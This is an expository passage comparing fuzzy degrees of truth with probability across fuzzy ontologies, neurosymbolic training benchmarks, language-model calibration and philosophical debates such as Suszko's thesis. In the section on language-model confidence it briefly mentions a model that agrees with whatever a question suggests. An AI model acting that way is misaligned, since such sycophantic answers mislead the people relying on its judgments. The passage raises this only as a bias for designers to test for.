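Umberto Straccia published a decision procedure for such a logic in 2001, using Zadeh's minimum and maximum. Others extended the approach to the product and to Łukasiewicz's formulas. It seemed to work there too for some years, but general rules that apply to everybody in the ontology, such as the one about tall guests, caused problems.

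Suppose a hotel's ontology says that every guest was recommended by a guest whose degree of tallness equals the degree to which the first guest is "tall and tall". If "and" takes the minimum of the two degrees, a guest who is tall to degree 0.5 could have recommended himself, because "tall and tall" is also true to degree 0.5. If "and" multiplies the degrees, his recommender must be tall to degree 0.25, that guest's recommender to degree 0.0625, and so on. The degrees never repeat, so the rule can be satisfied only with infinitely many guests. Fernando Bobillo, Félix Bou and Straccia showed in 2011 that such ontologies exist, and that some published procedures gave wrong answers because they relied on the assumption that a finite number of individuals would always be enough.

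Consistency is undecidable in some of these logics, which means that no program can give the right answer for every ontology. Franz Baader and Rafael Peñaloza proved this in 2011 for a fuzzy description logic with general rules and the product, and other researchers proved it for Łukasiewicz's formulas. The proofs use degrees to store text. Under the product, a degree of 2 to the power −n can represent the number n, which can stand for a string of letters. Repeating a statement with "and" multiplies n, and joining it to another statement adds to n. Together, these operations can append letters to the string. The ontology can then encode the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching strings that no program can solve in general. This arithmetic is impossible with the minimum, because "A and A" always has the same value as A.

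Undecidability also depends on the rest of the language. Stefan Borgwardt, Felix Distel and Peñaloza found that it disappears for the product if "not" gives 0 to every statement that is even slightly true and the ontology states only minimum degrees. But the ontology is then consistent exactly when its two-valued version is. Two degrees above 0 always have a product above 0, so replacing every such degree by 1 creates no contradiction. The degrees still affect how true a conclusion is.

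A designer can also allow only a fixed list of degrees, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Reasoning is then decidable under any t-norm whose results are also on the list. A hotel seems to lose little by this, since it is unlikely to know John's tallness more precisely than to the nearest 0.1.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Fuzzy control is an established engineering tool. MathWorks sells a fuzzy logic toolbox for MATLAB that supports Mamdani and Sugeno rules, and an international standard, IEC 61131-7, covers fuzzy rules in industrial controllers. For uncertain facts, designers can use Bayesian networks or probabilistic programming languages such as ProbLog. Certainty factors are now found mainly in textbooks and small rule-based systems.

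Large ontologies remain two-valued. SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with more than 350,000 concepts, uses a simple description logic without degrees of truth, and OWL 2, the standard language for web ontologies, has none either. Bobillo and Straccia maintain the fuzzyDL reasoner and have proposed storing degrees in OWL 2 as annotations, which are comments attached to a statement. Fuzzy reasoners can read these annotations, but an ordinary OWL reasoner ignores them and treats the statement as fully true.

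## What do neural systems that use logic gain and lose with each kind of number?

People usually choose the numbers in a fuzzy controller or an ontology, but a neural network learns its numbers from examples. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of weighted sums, and its final outputs often lie between 0 and 1. A neurosymbolic system connects these outputs to logical rules.

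Suppose a hotel trains a network on images of guests at the front desk. One output is for A, "this guest is checking in", and the other is for B, "this guest is checking out". Exactly one of the two is true of every guest. The hotel can use this rule to train the network, but the designer has to decide whether an output of 0.5 is a degree of truth or a degree of belief.

### Why training needs values in between

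A network learns through many small changes to its weights. A program calculates a loss, which is higher the worse the outputs are, and then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss. These rates of change are called gradients. The program uses them to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so the network learns nothing where the gradients are zero.

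With two-valued truth, the gradients used to train a network are zero almost everywhere. Suppose a rule requires at least one of A and B to be true, and the network's outputs for them are 0.3 and 0.2. Rounding makes both statements false, which violates the rule. Raising 0.3 to 0.31 changes nothing after rounding, so the gradient gives no signal to raise either output. A graded version of the rule can agree with the two-valued one at 0 and 1 and change gradually in between.

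Researchers at first avoided the problem by setting a network's weights by hand so that it computed the rules exactly. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) points out that such rules can disappear as the network keeps learning from data. Many newer systems either add a penalty to the loss when the outputs break a rule, or apply the rule to the network's outputs as a fixed calculation. Both methods need a graded version of the rule.

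Fuzzy systems treat the outputs as degrees of truth and combine them with a t-norm. Logic Tensor Networks (2016) are an early example. Probabilistic systems treat the outputs as probabilities and add up the weights of the possible worlds in which the rule is true. DeepProbLog (2018) does this in a ProbLog program, with neural networks supplying the probabilities. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) uses the negative logarithm of this sum, which is the probability that a randomly drawn world satisfies the rule, as a penalty in the loss. The paper proves that this penalty is the only one that satisfies a short list of assumptions.

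De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, bring these systems under one definition. For each possible world, a system multiplies the truth value of the formula by the weight that the network gives the world, and then it adds up the products. The systems differ in what they put into this sum:

| System | Truth in each world | What the network supplies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
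| Logic Tensor Networks | Graded | One graded world | Degree of truth in that world |
| NeuPSL, a neural form of probabilistic soft logic | Graded, with Łukasiewicz's formulas | A probability distribution over graded worlds | Usually an average degree of truth |
| DeepProbLog | Two-valued | Independent probabilities for the basic statements | Probability of the formula |

De Smet and De Raedt list 26 systems and class the semantics of ten as fuzzy. Another 13 keep truth two-valued, one uses possibilistic logic, and two compute truth values with neural networks.

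Their running example is the rule that an academic is happy only with a coffee or a publication. Suppose "happy" has the value 1 and "coffee" and "publication" have 0.5 each. In Łukasiewicz logic, the values for coffee and publication add up to 1, so the rule is completely true. If the numbers are independent probabilities, there is a 0.25 probability that the academic is happy without having either, so the rule has a probability of only 0.75. Training a network on this rule with Łukasiewicz's formulas would therefore leave the values unchanged, while training it with probabilities would still push the values for coffee and publication up.

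### "Exactly one" in two phrasings

The hotel can write its rule in at least two ways that are equivalent in two-valued logic:

- A or B, and not both.
- A and not B, or B and not A.

If both outputs are 0.5, the phrasings get these values:

| Phrasing | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Probability, with independent outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A or B) and not (A and B) | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 1 | 0.5 |
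| (A and not B) or (B and not A) | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0 | 0.5 |

Product logic gives "A or B" and "not both" the value 0.75 each, and multiplies them to get 0.5625. Both values are correct probabilities, but multiplying them is a mistake because the two parts are not independent. Each part excludes a different one of the four worlds, and the two worlds that remain have a total weight of 0.5. For the other phrasing, product logic gives "A and not B" and "B and not A" 0.25 each, then subtracts 0.0625 for their overlap, although no world makes both true.

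*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) describes product logic as the fuzzy logic that matches probability when all events are independent. In the hotel example, A and B are independent, but product logic still doesn't match probability because the compound statements built from them are not independent. *LTLZinc* (2025), which introduces a set of tests for neurosymbolic systems, states that the product overestimates probabilities when events are not independent. The second phrasing in the hotel example shows that it can also underestimate them.

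If the two outputs are a and b, the probability of the rule is a + b − 2ab. Product logic overestimates this by ab(1 − a)(1 − b) in the first phrasing and underestimates it by the same amount in the second. For one rule about two statements, the error is therefore small. It is never more than 0.0625, and it is zero when either output is 0 or 1. Łukasiewicz's formulas can make the same rule completely true in one phrasing and completely false in the other. The minimum always gives both phrasings the same value.

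A network learns from gradients, so the way these values change also matters. When both outputs are exactly 0.5, the probability and both product values have zero slope, because the rule gives no reason to prefer A to B. Suppose the images have already moved A to 0.6 while B is still at 0.5. Lowering B by 0.01 then raises the probability and both product values by 0.002. But raising A by 0.01 has no effect on the probability, lowers the product value of the first phrasing by about 0.0005 and raises that of the second by the same amount. Training on the rule therefore pushes A slightly down with the first phrasing and slightly up with the second, although both phrasings express the same rule.

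Probability avoids this because it depends only on which worlds make the rule true. The 0.5 still assumes that A and B are independent. If the network's last layer makes the outputs add up to 1, and the designer reads them as the chances of a single choice between A and B, then the worlds with both or neither have probability 0 and the rule has probability 1. If A and B were always true together, the rule would have probability 0. Systems such as DeepProbLog start from independent statements, but they can represent dependence by adding more of these statements. For example, to let an earthquake depend on a burglary, a designer can use one network for "earthquake if there is a burglary" and another for "earthquake if there isn't", and use logical rules to select between them.

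The probabilistic penalty also works for longer lists of labels. *Semantic Loss Application to Entity Relation Recognition* (2020) used it to teach a network that each name in a text has exactly one type, such as person or place. For each label, the program multiplies its probability by the probabilities that each of the others is false, then adds the results. With outputs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 0.504 + 0.054 + 0.014 = 0.572. The program needs only three of the eight worlds, those in which exactly one label is true.

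### Paying for the sum over worlds

Few rules have such a short list of worlds. Computing exact probabilities requires weighted model counting, the method ProbLog uses, which takes exponential time in the worst case. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) shows how a system can avoid listing the worlds. Its example is an alarm that should go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. A compiler rewrites this condition as "a burglary, or an earthquake and no burglary". The two alternatives can't both be true, so the system can add their probabilities. If one network gives a burglary a probability of 0.1 and another gives an earthquake 0.2, the probability of the alarm is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

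The second phrasing of the hotel's rule already has this form, which is why adding 0.25 and 0.25 gives the right answer. For other rules, compiling may take a long time and produce a very large result. However, each rule has to be compiled only once, and the system can then reuse the result for every training example.

Fuzzy logic needs no such step, because it calculates with the rule as written. Derkinderen and colleagues nevertheless call its use in neurosymbolic AI "often relatively naive". They object that many designers treat it as a smoothed version of two-valued logic, which makes the results harder to interpret, especially when one inference builds on another.

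Their software, DeepLog, can switch between these methods without changing anything else. In one test, it is given two numbers made of handwritten digits and learns only from their sum, without labels for the individual digits. The table gives the median percentage of correct sums over ten runs.

| Method | One digit each | Two digits | Four digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 97.9 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
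| Product | 97.9 | 96.1 | 91.7 |
| Minimum | 64.2 | 36.5 | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Network without logic | 97.5 | 79.4 | 0 |

The product did as well as probability here. It was less reliable with a more compact version of the addition rules, where two of the ten runs failed for four-digit and ten-digit numbers. Derkinderen and colleagues attribute these failures to the assumption that different ways of reaching a conclusion are independent.

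The product was no faster than probability in this test either. With the compact rules and ten-digit numbers, it took 15.8 milliseconds per batch of examples, while probability took 6.1. Each sum can come about in several ways, but no two of them can be true at once, so the rules don't need compiling. Probability can then just add two numbers, whereas product logic also has to subtract their product. When the task was to recognise valid 4 × 4 sudokus from images of their digits, both methods scored 99.7%, but the product took 115 seconds to train and probability took 54. Łukasiewicz's formulas scored 50%, no better than a network without logic. The minimum scored 99.2%, far better than on addition, so a formula that does poorly on one task can still do well on another.

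A hybrid that averages degrees of truth over graded worlds, as NeuPSL does, usually scored slightly lower than plain fuzzy logic. On the sudokus, its training sometimes got stuck because the network learned to give every digit the same degree of truth, whatever the image showed.

These figures come from systems that apply the rules as a fixed last step. Using the rules only as a penalty in the loss helped much less. With four-digit numbers, the probabilistic penalty left accuracy at 0.04%, and none of the fuzzy penalties got above 1%. With a penalty, the network has to learn to add as well as to read the numbers, whereas a fixed last step does the addition for it. The comparison may understate how well penalties can work, because DeepLog gave the penalty and the ordinary loss equal weight. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) describes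 weighting the penalty as the usual practice, and designers can tune that weight.

Exact probabilities are slow to compute partly because of the software. For three-digit numbers, the original DeepProbLog took 0.13 seconds per question, while DeepLog's version took 0.0024 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.00015 on a graphics processor. Better software makes larger problems practical, but it doesn't remove the limit on their size. With the original addition rules, going from three digits to four still multiplied the time on the graphics processor by about 350.

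### Rules about time

A larger comparison by Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, favours fuzzy logic. It uses rules about the order of events, such as "do not package until inspection has been completed". The system receives sequences of images, each labelled only by whether the whole sequence obeys the rules, and has to work out what the individual images show.

The first experiment compared the three t-norms on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, averaging the results over ten runs in each of four settings. The number of categories grows with the number of rules.

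| T-norm | Images correct, two categories | Images correct, eight categories | Sequences correct, eight categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 99.9% | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Minimum | 99.9% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 37.6% | 87.7% |

The gradients explain most of this. A rule that must hold at every moment joins many statements with "and". Under the minimum, only the lowest value affects the result, so the network learns from only one image in the sequence. Under Łukasiewicz's formula, the result and its gradient are both 0 unless the average value is very high. For ten statements, the average must exceed 0.9, which happens in fewer than one in three million combinations of values. An untrained network's outputs are mostly in the middle of the scale, so it will hardly ever produce such a combination.

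The product gives every image some influence, though that influence can be weak. If ten statements each have the value 0.5, raising one of them by 0.01 raises their product by only about 0.00002. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that the product's gradients vanish as values approach 0, and that taking logarithms partly solves the problem. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each statement's influence no longer depends on the values of the others.

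The t-norm that best preserves the logic is not the one that trains best. Andreoni and colleagues prove that the usual equivalences between statements about time all hold under the minimum, but that some fail under the product and Łukasiewicz t-norms. For example, "A holds until B does, if B ever does" should be equivalent to "A holds until B does, and B does happen, or A holds throughout". Suppose A has the values 0.5 and 0.4 at two successive moments and B has 0.6 and 0.7. The two phrasings then get 0.764 and 0.792 under the product, 1 and 0.8 under Łukasiewicz, and 0.6 for both under the minimum. A designer who wants equivalent rules to have the same effect would therefore choose the minimum, but with eight categories the resulting network misclassifies four images out of five.

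Andreoni and colleagues then compared their method, using the product, with two systems that first translate the rules into an automaton, a diagram of states that the program steps through one image at a time. One of these, FuzzyA, also uses product logic. The other, NeSyA, calculates exact probabilities. These are the results for eight categories and sequences of 200 images:

| System | Images correct | Sequences correct | Seconds per training round spent on logic |
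| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct fuzzy evaluation | 95.6% | 94.7% | 1.6 |
| FuzzyA (automaton, product) | 92.2% | 86.3% | 23.8 |
| NeSyA (automaton, probability) | 95.0% | 92.9% | 32.6 |

Direct evaluation was about 20 times as fast as exact probability and slightly more accurate. On simpler rules, all three systems were about equally accurate, though NeSyA was sometimes ahead by a fraction of a percentage point. Nobody has explained why exact probabilities did worse on the longest sequences.

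Most of the time saved comes from not using the automaton, whose size can grow extremely fast with the length of the rules. FuzzyA, which keeps the automaton but calculates with fuzzy values, still takes almost three quarters of NeSyA's time. Fuzzy logic contributes indirectly because it is truth-functional, which lets a program work through a rule piece by piece without tracking which worlds the pieces have in common. An exact probability calculation has to track these shared worlds, which NeSyA does with the automaton and model counting.

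Andreoni and colleagues' images show real handwriting and clothing, but the sequences are artificial, as are DeepLog's sums and sudokus. In both studies, each basic statement is either true or false, since an image either comes from the category "7" or doesn't. An output of 0.5 for "this is a 7" is therefore a degree of belief, even in a system that combines it with fuzzy "and" and "or". The good results for the product are evidence that a rough calculation with beliefs can be enough to train a network, but not that fuzzy logic represents vague statements well, because the tests contain none.

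### What the outputs stand for

A system can also give the right final answer when its numbers don't mean what their labels suggest. With the minimum and eight categories, Andreoni and colleagues' system classified 86% of sequences correctly but only 20% of images, where random guessing would get about 12.5% right. Anyone who read its outputs for an image as the probabilities of the categories would usually be misled.

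Sometimes the rules don't determine what the outputs stand for. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in a valid sudoku gives another valid sudoku, so a network that learns only which grids are valid may mistake each digit for the other and still judge every grid correctly. Similarly, the hotel's "exactly one" rule still holds if the network takes every guest who is checking in to be checking out. These solutions are called reasoning shortcuts, and the hotel needs at least a few labelled images to exclude this one, whichever kind of number it uses.

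D'Avila Garcez and Odense address the general question of when a network represents a piece of knowledge. Their answer depends on an encoding map, which assigns possible worlds to the network's states. If any map were allowed, every network would represent every knowledge base. They compare this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar, if one may freely decide which states of the wall count as which states of the program. Similarly, whether an output of 0.5 represents a degree of truth, a degree of belief, or neither depends on what the designer connects it to and whether training has made that connection hold.

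In their account, fuzzy logic assumes that the world is vague and probabilistic logic that it is crisp. The choice also affects how well a network appears to follow its rules. Suppose three outputs are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and the knowledge base requires the first two statements to be true and the third false. The third output then counts as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Their probabilistic measure of fit is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192, while their fuzzy measure is 0.4 if "and" is the minimum. A developer can't compare two networks by such scores unless both scores were calculated the same way.

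### What does a language model's confidence measure?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If someone asks it whether a claim is true, it therefore assigns the answer "true" a probability between 0 and 1. The model can also write "I am 80% sure", but that figure is part of its text and need not match the probability of "true".

For sharp claims, researchers can check either number against the facts. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 are true, about 80% of those it scores at 0.8, and so on. This test needs a list of correct answers, and "a man of 1.75 m is tall" may not have a correct answer. Researchers could use the answers of 100 people instead, but the test would then measure how well the model predicts what people say.

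The usual training method leads to the same reading. According to *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), most neurosymbolic classifiers use a loss called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. If half of the training examples label a 1.75 m man "tall" and half don't, the average loss is 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.92 for a prediction of 0.8. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the share of examples that use the word, which is close to Elkan's suggestion that a degree of truth might be the probability that someone applies the label.

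Such a share obeys the laws of probability, so taking the minimum is the wrong way to combine these numbers. Developers usually train language models further to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The probability of "true" then also depends on which answers were rewarded, and may no longer match any share of texts or people.

So the same 0.5 can have several causes. The last column of the table gives the results expected from a model that handles each case correctly.

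| Claim and what the model has been told | What 0.5 could record | A check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "John is over 1.80 m"; nothing about his height | Missing information | Give his height: the answer should move close to 0 or 1 |
| "John is tall"; he measures 1.75 m | Divided use of the word "tall" | Give his height to the millimetre: the answer should hardly move |
| "John is over 1.80 m and weighs over 90 kg"; he measures 1.83 m and weighs 80 kg | Half marks for a claim that is false as a whole | Ask about each part: one answer should be near 1 and the other near 0 |
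| "John is over 1.80 m"; his passport and his medical file disagree | A dispute between sources | Ask what each document implies: one answer should be near 1 and the other near 0 |

A model that is calibrated on sharp questions may still fail these checks. If the test contained few claims with several parts, 70% of the claims the model gives 0.7 could be true even though it gives 0.5 to every half-right claim. A program that passes the model's answers to a logical reasoner can avoid this problem by first splitting such claims into parts, then letting the reasoner apply "and".

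A single probability also can't distinguish a dispute from a lack of information. The probabilities of "true" and "false" must add up to 1, so strong support for both looks the same as no support for either. A designer can avoid this by asking the model separately whether there is good reason to accept the claim and whether there is good reason to reject it. Answers of 0.9 and 0.8 suggest a dispute, and answers of 0.1 and 0.2 suggest that the model has little information. Converting each answer to yes or no with a cut-off at 0.5 gives the two entries that Belnap's computer keeps for each statement. A reasoner can then combine them with Belnap's tables.

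The cut-off discards information, since 0.51 and 0.99 become the same entry. A more serious problem is that Belnap had several informants in mind, whereas here one model gives both answers. If the model tends to agree with whatever a question suggests, it will accept and reject the same claim even when no source disputes it. The designer can test for this tendency by asking both questions about settled claims, such as the height of a guest the hotel has just measured.

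Borderline cases remain a problem for this method. A model might reasonably find reasons both for and against calling a 1.75 m man "tall". The reasoner would then store the same entry for him as for a guest with two conflicting documents. Checking the documents could settle the guest's case but not the man's, so the program also has to record that "tall" is vague.

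## Can true-or-false statements do all the work?

A program can use a true-or-false statement to record that "tall" is vague, or that John is tall to degree 0.5. So it isn't obvious that degrees of truth can express anything that two-valued statements can't. Logicians have argued about this since the 1970s as a question about formal systems. In 2024 several AI researchers argued about the related question of whether anyone who wants to understand the world should reason in terms of true or false statements at all.

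A designer can certainly write a fuzzy system as a two-valued knowledge base:

- The degree of "Karl is tall" is 0.7.
- The degree of "Karl is heavy" is 0.6.
- For any statements A and B, the degree of "A and B" is the lower of their degrees.

In two-valued logic, these statements entail that the degree of "Karl is tall and heavy" is 0.6. The knowledge base contains neither the claim that Karl is tall nor its denial, only statements about the degree of the quoted sentence "Karl is tall". Logicians do the same when they prove theorems about t-norms in ordinary mathematics. *A note on Grigoriev and Zaitsev's system CNL$^2_4$* (2025) quotes the philosopher Susan Haack, who concluded that a many-valued logic needn't involve truth values besides true and false.

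### Suszko's two values

The Polish logician Roman Suszko went further. In 1977 he wrote that "any multiplication of logical values is a mad idea", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suszko's Thesis* reports. The thesis rests on a theorem about which conclusions follow from which premises. It covers every logic that meets three conditions set by Alfred Tarski:

- Every premise follows from itself.
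- Adding premises never removes a conclusion.
- Inferences can be chained: whatever follows from the conclusions also follows from the original premises.

Most fuzzy logics meet all three conditions. They designate certain degrees of truth, usually only 1, and a conclusion follows if it has a designated degree whenever all the premises do. Suszko's reduction replaces each designated degree with 1 and every other degree with 0. Whether a conclusion follows depends only on which degrees are designated, so the reduction leaves every inference unchanged.

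The theorem doesn't require starting with degrees of truth. *Suszko's Thesis and Many-valued Logical Structures* (Roy, Basu and Chakraborty, 2024) describes a construction that uses only the three conditions. For every possible set of statements, it creates an assignment that gives 1 to everything that follows from the set and 0 to everything else. If A follows from some premises, any assignment that gives the premises 1 also gives A 1, because inferences can be chained. If A doesn't follow, the assignment built from the premises gives each of them 1 and gives A 0. Together, the assignments reproduce the original logic. But a 1 means only that a statement follows from the set used to build the assignment, which is much weaker than being true.

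### What the reduction loses

Suppose the hotel uses Łukasiewicz logic with 1 as the only designated degree. John, at 1.75 m, is tall to degree 0.5, and another guest, Mia, at 1.60 m, is tall to degree 0. The reduction gives 0 to both "John is tall" and "Mia is tall". "John is not tall" is true to degree 0.5, so it also becomes 0, but "Mia is not tall" is true to degree 1 and becomes 1. The reduced value of A therefore does not determine the reduced value of "not A".

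Suszko knew that the reduction usually destroys truth-functionality. Chemla and Egré (2017), in *Suszko's Problem*, quote the logician Josep Maria Font's complaint that this makes it "difficult to call it a semantics". *Two's Company* (2005) treats the choice between two values and truth tables as a trade-off to be settled on practical grounds. Chemla and Egré find a class of logics in which a modified reduction keeps the tables, but Łukasiewicz's "not" falls outside it. There are only four possible two-valued tables for a word like "not", and none reproduces the behaviour of Łukasiewicz's.

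The reduction still preserves some information about degrees. With Łukasiewicz's "or", "John is tall or John is tall" is completely true if "John is tall" is at least half true. The reduction then gives the compound sentence 1, while the same sentence about a guest who is tall to degree 0.25 gets 0. Longer formulas set the threshold at other fractions. Together, the reduced values of all the compound statements about John determine his degree, but they replace one number with an infinite list of yes-or-no entries. If the connectives are instead the minimum and its residuum, the list preserves only the ranking of degrees. A two-valued translation was much simpler for databases with nulls because it had to reproduce only a few truth values.

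### Malinowski's reply

Another Polish logician, Grzegorz Malinowski, answered Suszko in 1990 with a kind of inference that the reduction can't handle. People often reason from hypotheses they have neither accepted nor rejected. In Malinowski's version of "follows", a conclusion must be accepted whenever no premise is rejected. Let 1 stand for accepted, 0 for rejected and 0.5 for neither. A statement with the value 0.5 can serve as a premise but not as a conclusion, so it doesn't follow from itself. If "follows" means that the conclusion has the value 1 whenever all the premises do, every statement follows from itself, so two values can't reproduce Malinowski's relation.

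The reverse arrangement requires the premises to be accepted, but it only requires that nobody reject the conclusion. Inferences then can't always be chained. Some philosophers use this to block the sorites paradox. Each step from one guest to another a millimetre shorter is valid, but its conclusion may be one that nobody rejects and yet isn't accepted, so it can't serve as the next premise.

Chemla and Egré prove how many truth values such logics can need, and two other groups proved this independently. All the logics in the table meet Tarski's condition that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion.

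| Does every statement follow from itself? | Can inferences be chained? | Most values needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | 3 |
| No | No | 4 |

The numbers come from asking two yes-or-no questions about each statement, whether it is good enough to be a premise and whether it is good enough to be a conclusion. If the two standards are unrelated, there are four possible pairs of answers. If one standard is stricter than the other, there are three, and if the standards are the same, there are two.

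Roy and colleagues also give every logic in the table a two-valued semantics by using one two-valued assignment for the premises and another for the conclusion. They conclude that whether Suszko's thesis is true depends on what one counts as a semantics.

These counts are unrelated to how many degrees "tall" has. *Multiplying logical values* distinguishes the values that statements refer to from the division of those values into designated and undesignated, which defines inference. Suszko's theorem is about the division, so it would apply even if John really were half tall. Equating "designated" with "true" requires the further assumption that valid inference is whatever preserves truth. A hotel might designate every degree above 0.8 just to decide when to order a long bed, without treating those degrees as true.

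### Is the two-valuedness only one level up?

Font suggests reading Suszko's two values as the truth values of the theory about the logic, rather than those of the logic itself. *Reduction of Many-valued into Two-valued Modal Logics* (2011) explicitly makes this distinction for its own translation, in which a two-valued modal formula describes the original statement, which stays many-valued.

Roy and colleagues ask what happens if the upper level is graded too. In the theory of graded consequence, a conclusion can follow from its premises to a degree, so "B follows from A" needn't be simply true or false. They define a many-valued logic as one whose higher levels, up to some chosen level, also have more than two values. Their own proofs, however, use ordinary two-valued mathematics, and several are proofs by contradiction. One can always describe a graded level from a two-valued level above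 it, but one can also describe two-valued logic as the special case of fuzzy logic in which every degree is 0 or 1. The formal results therefore don't show whether a person or program should think in two values or in degrees.

### Ngo's four kinds of "kinda true"

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that two-valued statements are the wrong starting point. His target was Bayesian epistemology, the view that an ideal reasoner gives each statement a degree of belief that obeys the laws of probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem. That view takes for granted that every statement is true or false, as Cox's theorem does. Ngo gives four reasons to doubt it:

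- Words such as "large", "quiet" and "happy" are vague, and they can apply more or less well.
- "There's a grocery store 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true but is almost certainly not exactly true.
- Truth depends on context. A thirsty person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, hears "yes", can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of an eggplant.
- Some sentences make no sense. "There's a tiger in my house" is false, so its negation is true. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense, and so is its negation.

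Ngo thinks all four come from concepts with fluid boundaries, and that a scale from 0 to 1 is less wrong than a choice between two values. But he doesn't recommend adopting all of fuzzy logic, he can't explain what makes a statement true to one degree rather than another, and he concedes that a single scale may be too simple. The last example supports that worry. If nonsense had degree 0, the usual rule for "not" would make its negation completely true, and if it had degree 0.5, it would look like a borderline case.

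### Metres of error and hidden meanings

John Wentworth, who also works on AI, replied that Ngo had found real problems but that fuzzy truth values were "a step in the wrong direction". If the shop is said to be 500 metres away and is actually 530, the useful figure is the error of 30 metres, which has units that a degree of truth lacks. "The shop is within 50 metres of the stated distance" is simply true. Whether 50 metres matters depends on the purpose, such as walking there or laying a cable.

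Wentworth responds to the eggplant example by saying that people interpret the same words differently in different contexts. A single number for "there is water in the refrigerator" leaves out the context and how listeners work it out. A Bayesian can treat what the speaker meant as a hidden variable, a quantity in the probabilistic model that nobody observes directly. Suppose a listener is 95% sure that "water" meant something to drink and 5% sure that it meant water in any form. If the refrigerator contains only an eggplant, the statement is false on the first meaning and true on the second, so its probability is 0.05. If the listener then learns that the speaker is looking for sources of damp, the probability rises towards 1.

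David Chapman, a former AI researcher from whom Ngo took the eggplant example, uses it on the website Meaningness to argue against probability. He says that "there is water in the refrigerator" is sort of true and also sort of false, each with a probability of nearly 1. These add up to nearly 2, but the probabilities of truth and falsity must add up to 1. Wentworth's hidden variable removes this difficulty because the two probabilities belong to different meanings of the sentence, and for each meaning the probabilities of truth and falsity add up to 1.

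Ngo objected that there may be no meaning for the listener to discover. Suppose a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Would humanity count as extinct if people had changed their genes until they were a different species, existed only as computer uploads, or were all frozen and awaiting revival? If the friend had never considered these cases, nothing determines which of them the prediction covered. The friend's answers might depend on how someone described each case.

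Wentworth accepted this and kept the hidden variable. Probability theory does not require every variable in a model to correspond to something in the world, so the friend's meaning can stay uncertain even for someone who knows the state of every particle in the friend's brain. He compared this to a standard model of a gas, in which the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Someone who knows every velocity can still only estimate the temperature. With 100 particles and a temperature of about 300 kelvin, the estimate would be uncertain by roughly 24 kelvin, and no further measurement could reduce that uncertainty.

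The mathematics works, but the resulting number may not be a degree of belief. De Finetti required the circumstances that would verify an event to be fixed in advance, and no circumstances would verify one reading of "extinct" over another. A probability distribution over meanings that nothing could settle has the same form as the weighted sharpenings of "tall", which leave open whether the result measures truth or belief. Wentworth's method therefore shows that two-valued statements can represent this kind of case, but Ngo can still say that they are representing vagueness.

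### A sentence about its own truth

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, defended fuzzy logic as "a step in the right direction" for a different reason. An agent may want to judge its beliefs in the same language in which it holds them. Tarski proved that a two-valued language can't contain its own word "true" if it can refer to its own sentences, because it could then form sentences such as "This sentence is false", which would be false if true and true if false.

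With degrees of truth, "This sentence is false" can have degree 0.5, because its degree x must equal 1 − x. Three values aren't enough for every such sentence. "This sentence is either false or half true" can't be false or half true, because it would then be completely true, and it can't be completely true, because it would then be false. A full scale from 0 to 1 solves this if every formula is continuous. Suppose the degree of "A is either false or half true" falls evenly from 1 to 0 as A's degree rises from 0.5 to 1. The sentence about itself can then be two thirds true, since 2 × (1 − 2/3) = 2/3. A continuous formula always has such a solution, because its graph runs from the left side of the unit square to the right and must meet the diagonal, where the formula's value equals x.

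However, the language can't contain "This sentence is less than completely true" in its exact sense, because its value would jump from 1 to 0 as the degree of truth reaches 1. It can contain only approximations whose values fall steeply near 1. The word "every" can bring the jumps back, because a statement about infinitely many cases may be discontinuous even if each case is continuous. Demski points to a complicated repair by the philosopher Hartry Field, who regards "true" as a vague word.

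This limits the easy translation at the start of the section. "The degree of 'Karl is tall' is 0.7" is a harmless two-valued statement as long as it belongs to a separate language that describes the fuzzy one. An agent with only one language, in which it can refer to its own sentences, can't have such exact statements about all of them. But Demski's argument concerns sentences about truth, which the eggplant example doesn't involve. For ordinary vague words, he claims more modestly that a degree of truth represents one kind of context, how strict the speaker is being. Anyone who counts John as tall has to count Karl as tall too, wherever they draw the line. The two meanings of "water" differ in more than strictness, so one number wouldn't be enough to represent them.

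### Ravens and ostrich licences

Chapman's main argument is that deduction from true premises always gives a true conclusion in two-valued logic, but deduction from premises that are only "sort of true" may not. Suppose "all ravens are black" is pretty much true because every raven is very dark grey. Then, for a raven named Huginn, "Huginn is black" is also pretty much true. But if the premise is pretty much true because nearly all ravens are black and a few are magenta, Huginn may be magenta, which would make the conclusion completely false.

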